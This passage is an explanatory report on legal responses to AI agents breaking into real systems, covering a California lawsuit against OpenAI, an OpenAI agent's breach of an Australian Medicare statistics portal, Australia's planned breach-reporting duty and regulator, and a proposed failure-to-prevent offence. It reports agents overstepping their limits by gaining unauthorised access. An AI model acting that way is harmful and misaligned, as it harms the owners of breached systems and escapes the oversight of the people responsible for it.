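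OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, since models from several companies have broken into real systems. But it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because OpenAI can foresee a problem that every developer knows about. No court has ruled on California's claims. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier lawsuit in which the plaintiff argued more simply that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." OpenAI says that case has no merit.

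Australia is planning new laws after an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, in June while researching public medical spending. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company learned of the breach in August and told the government in September. On 10 November the government accepted every recommendation of a review into the incident. Its plans include compulsory reporting by AI companies, a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and possible changes to criminal law for serious misconduct, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A parliamentary committee had also recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*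 (2026).

One option is to make it an offence for a company to fail to prevent harm by its AI system. Britain already has a roughly similar law on bribery. If someone working for a company pays a bribe to help its business, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this, even if its directors knew nothing about it. A similar law for AI agents would let a court ask questions it can answer, such as whether the company had restricted the agent's network access and whether anyone was monitoring it, instead of trying to establish somebody's intention. Australia has so far agreed only to consider the idea.

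HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news story, claims that the Medicare breach broke no existing law. Its evidence supports only a weaker claim, that the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Liability laws also don't help victims who never learn what happened. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian hearing that the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report such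 breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell the authorities. Until such a duty exists, a company whose agent breaks in unnoticed can often avoid a lawsuit by saying nothing.
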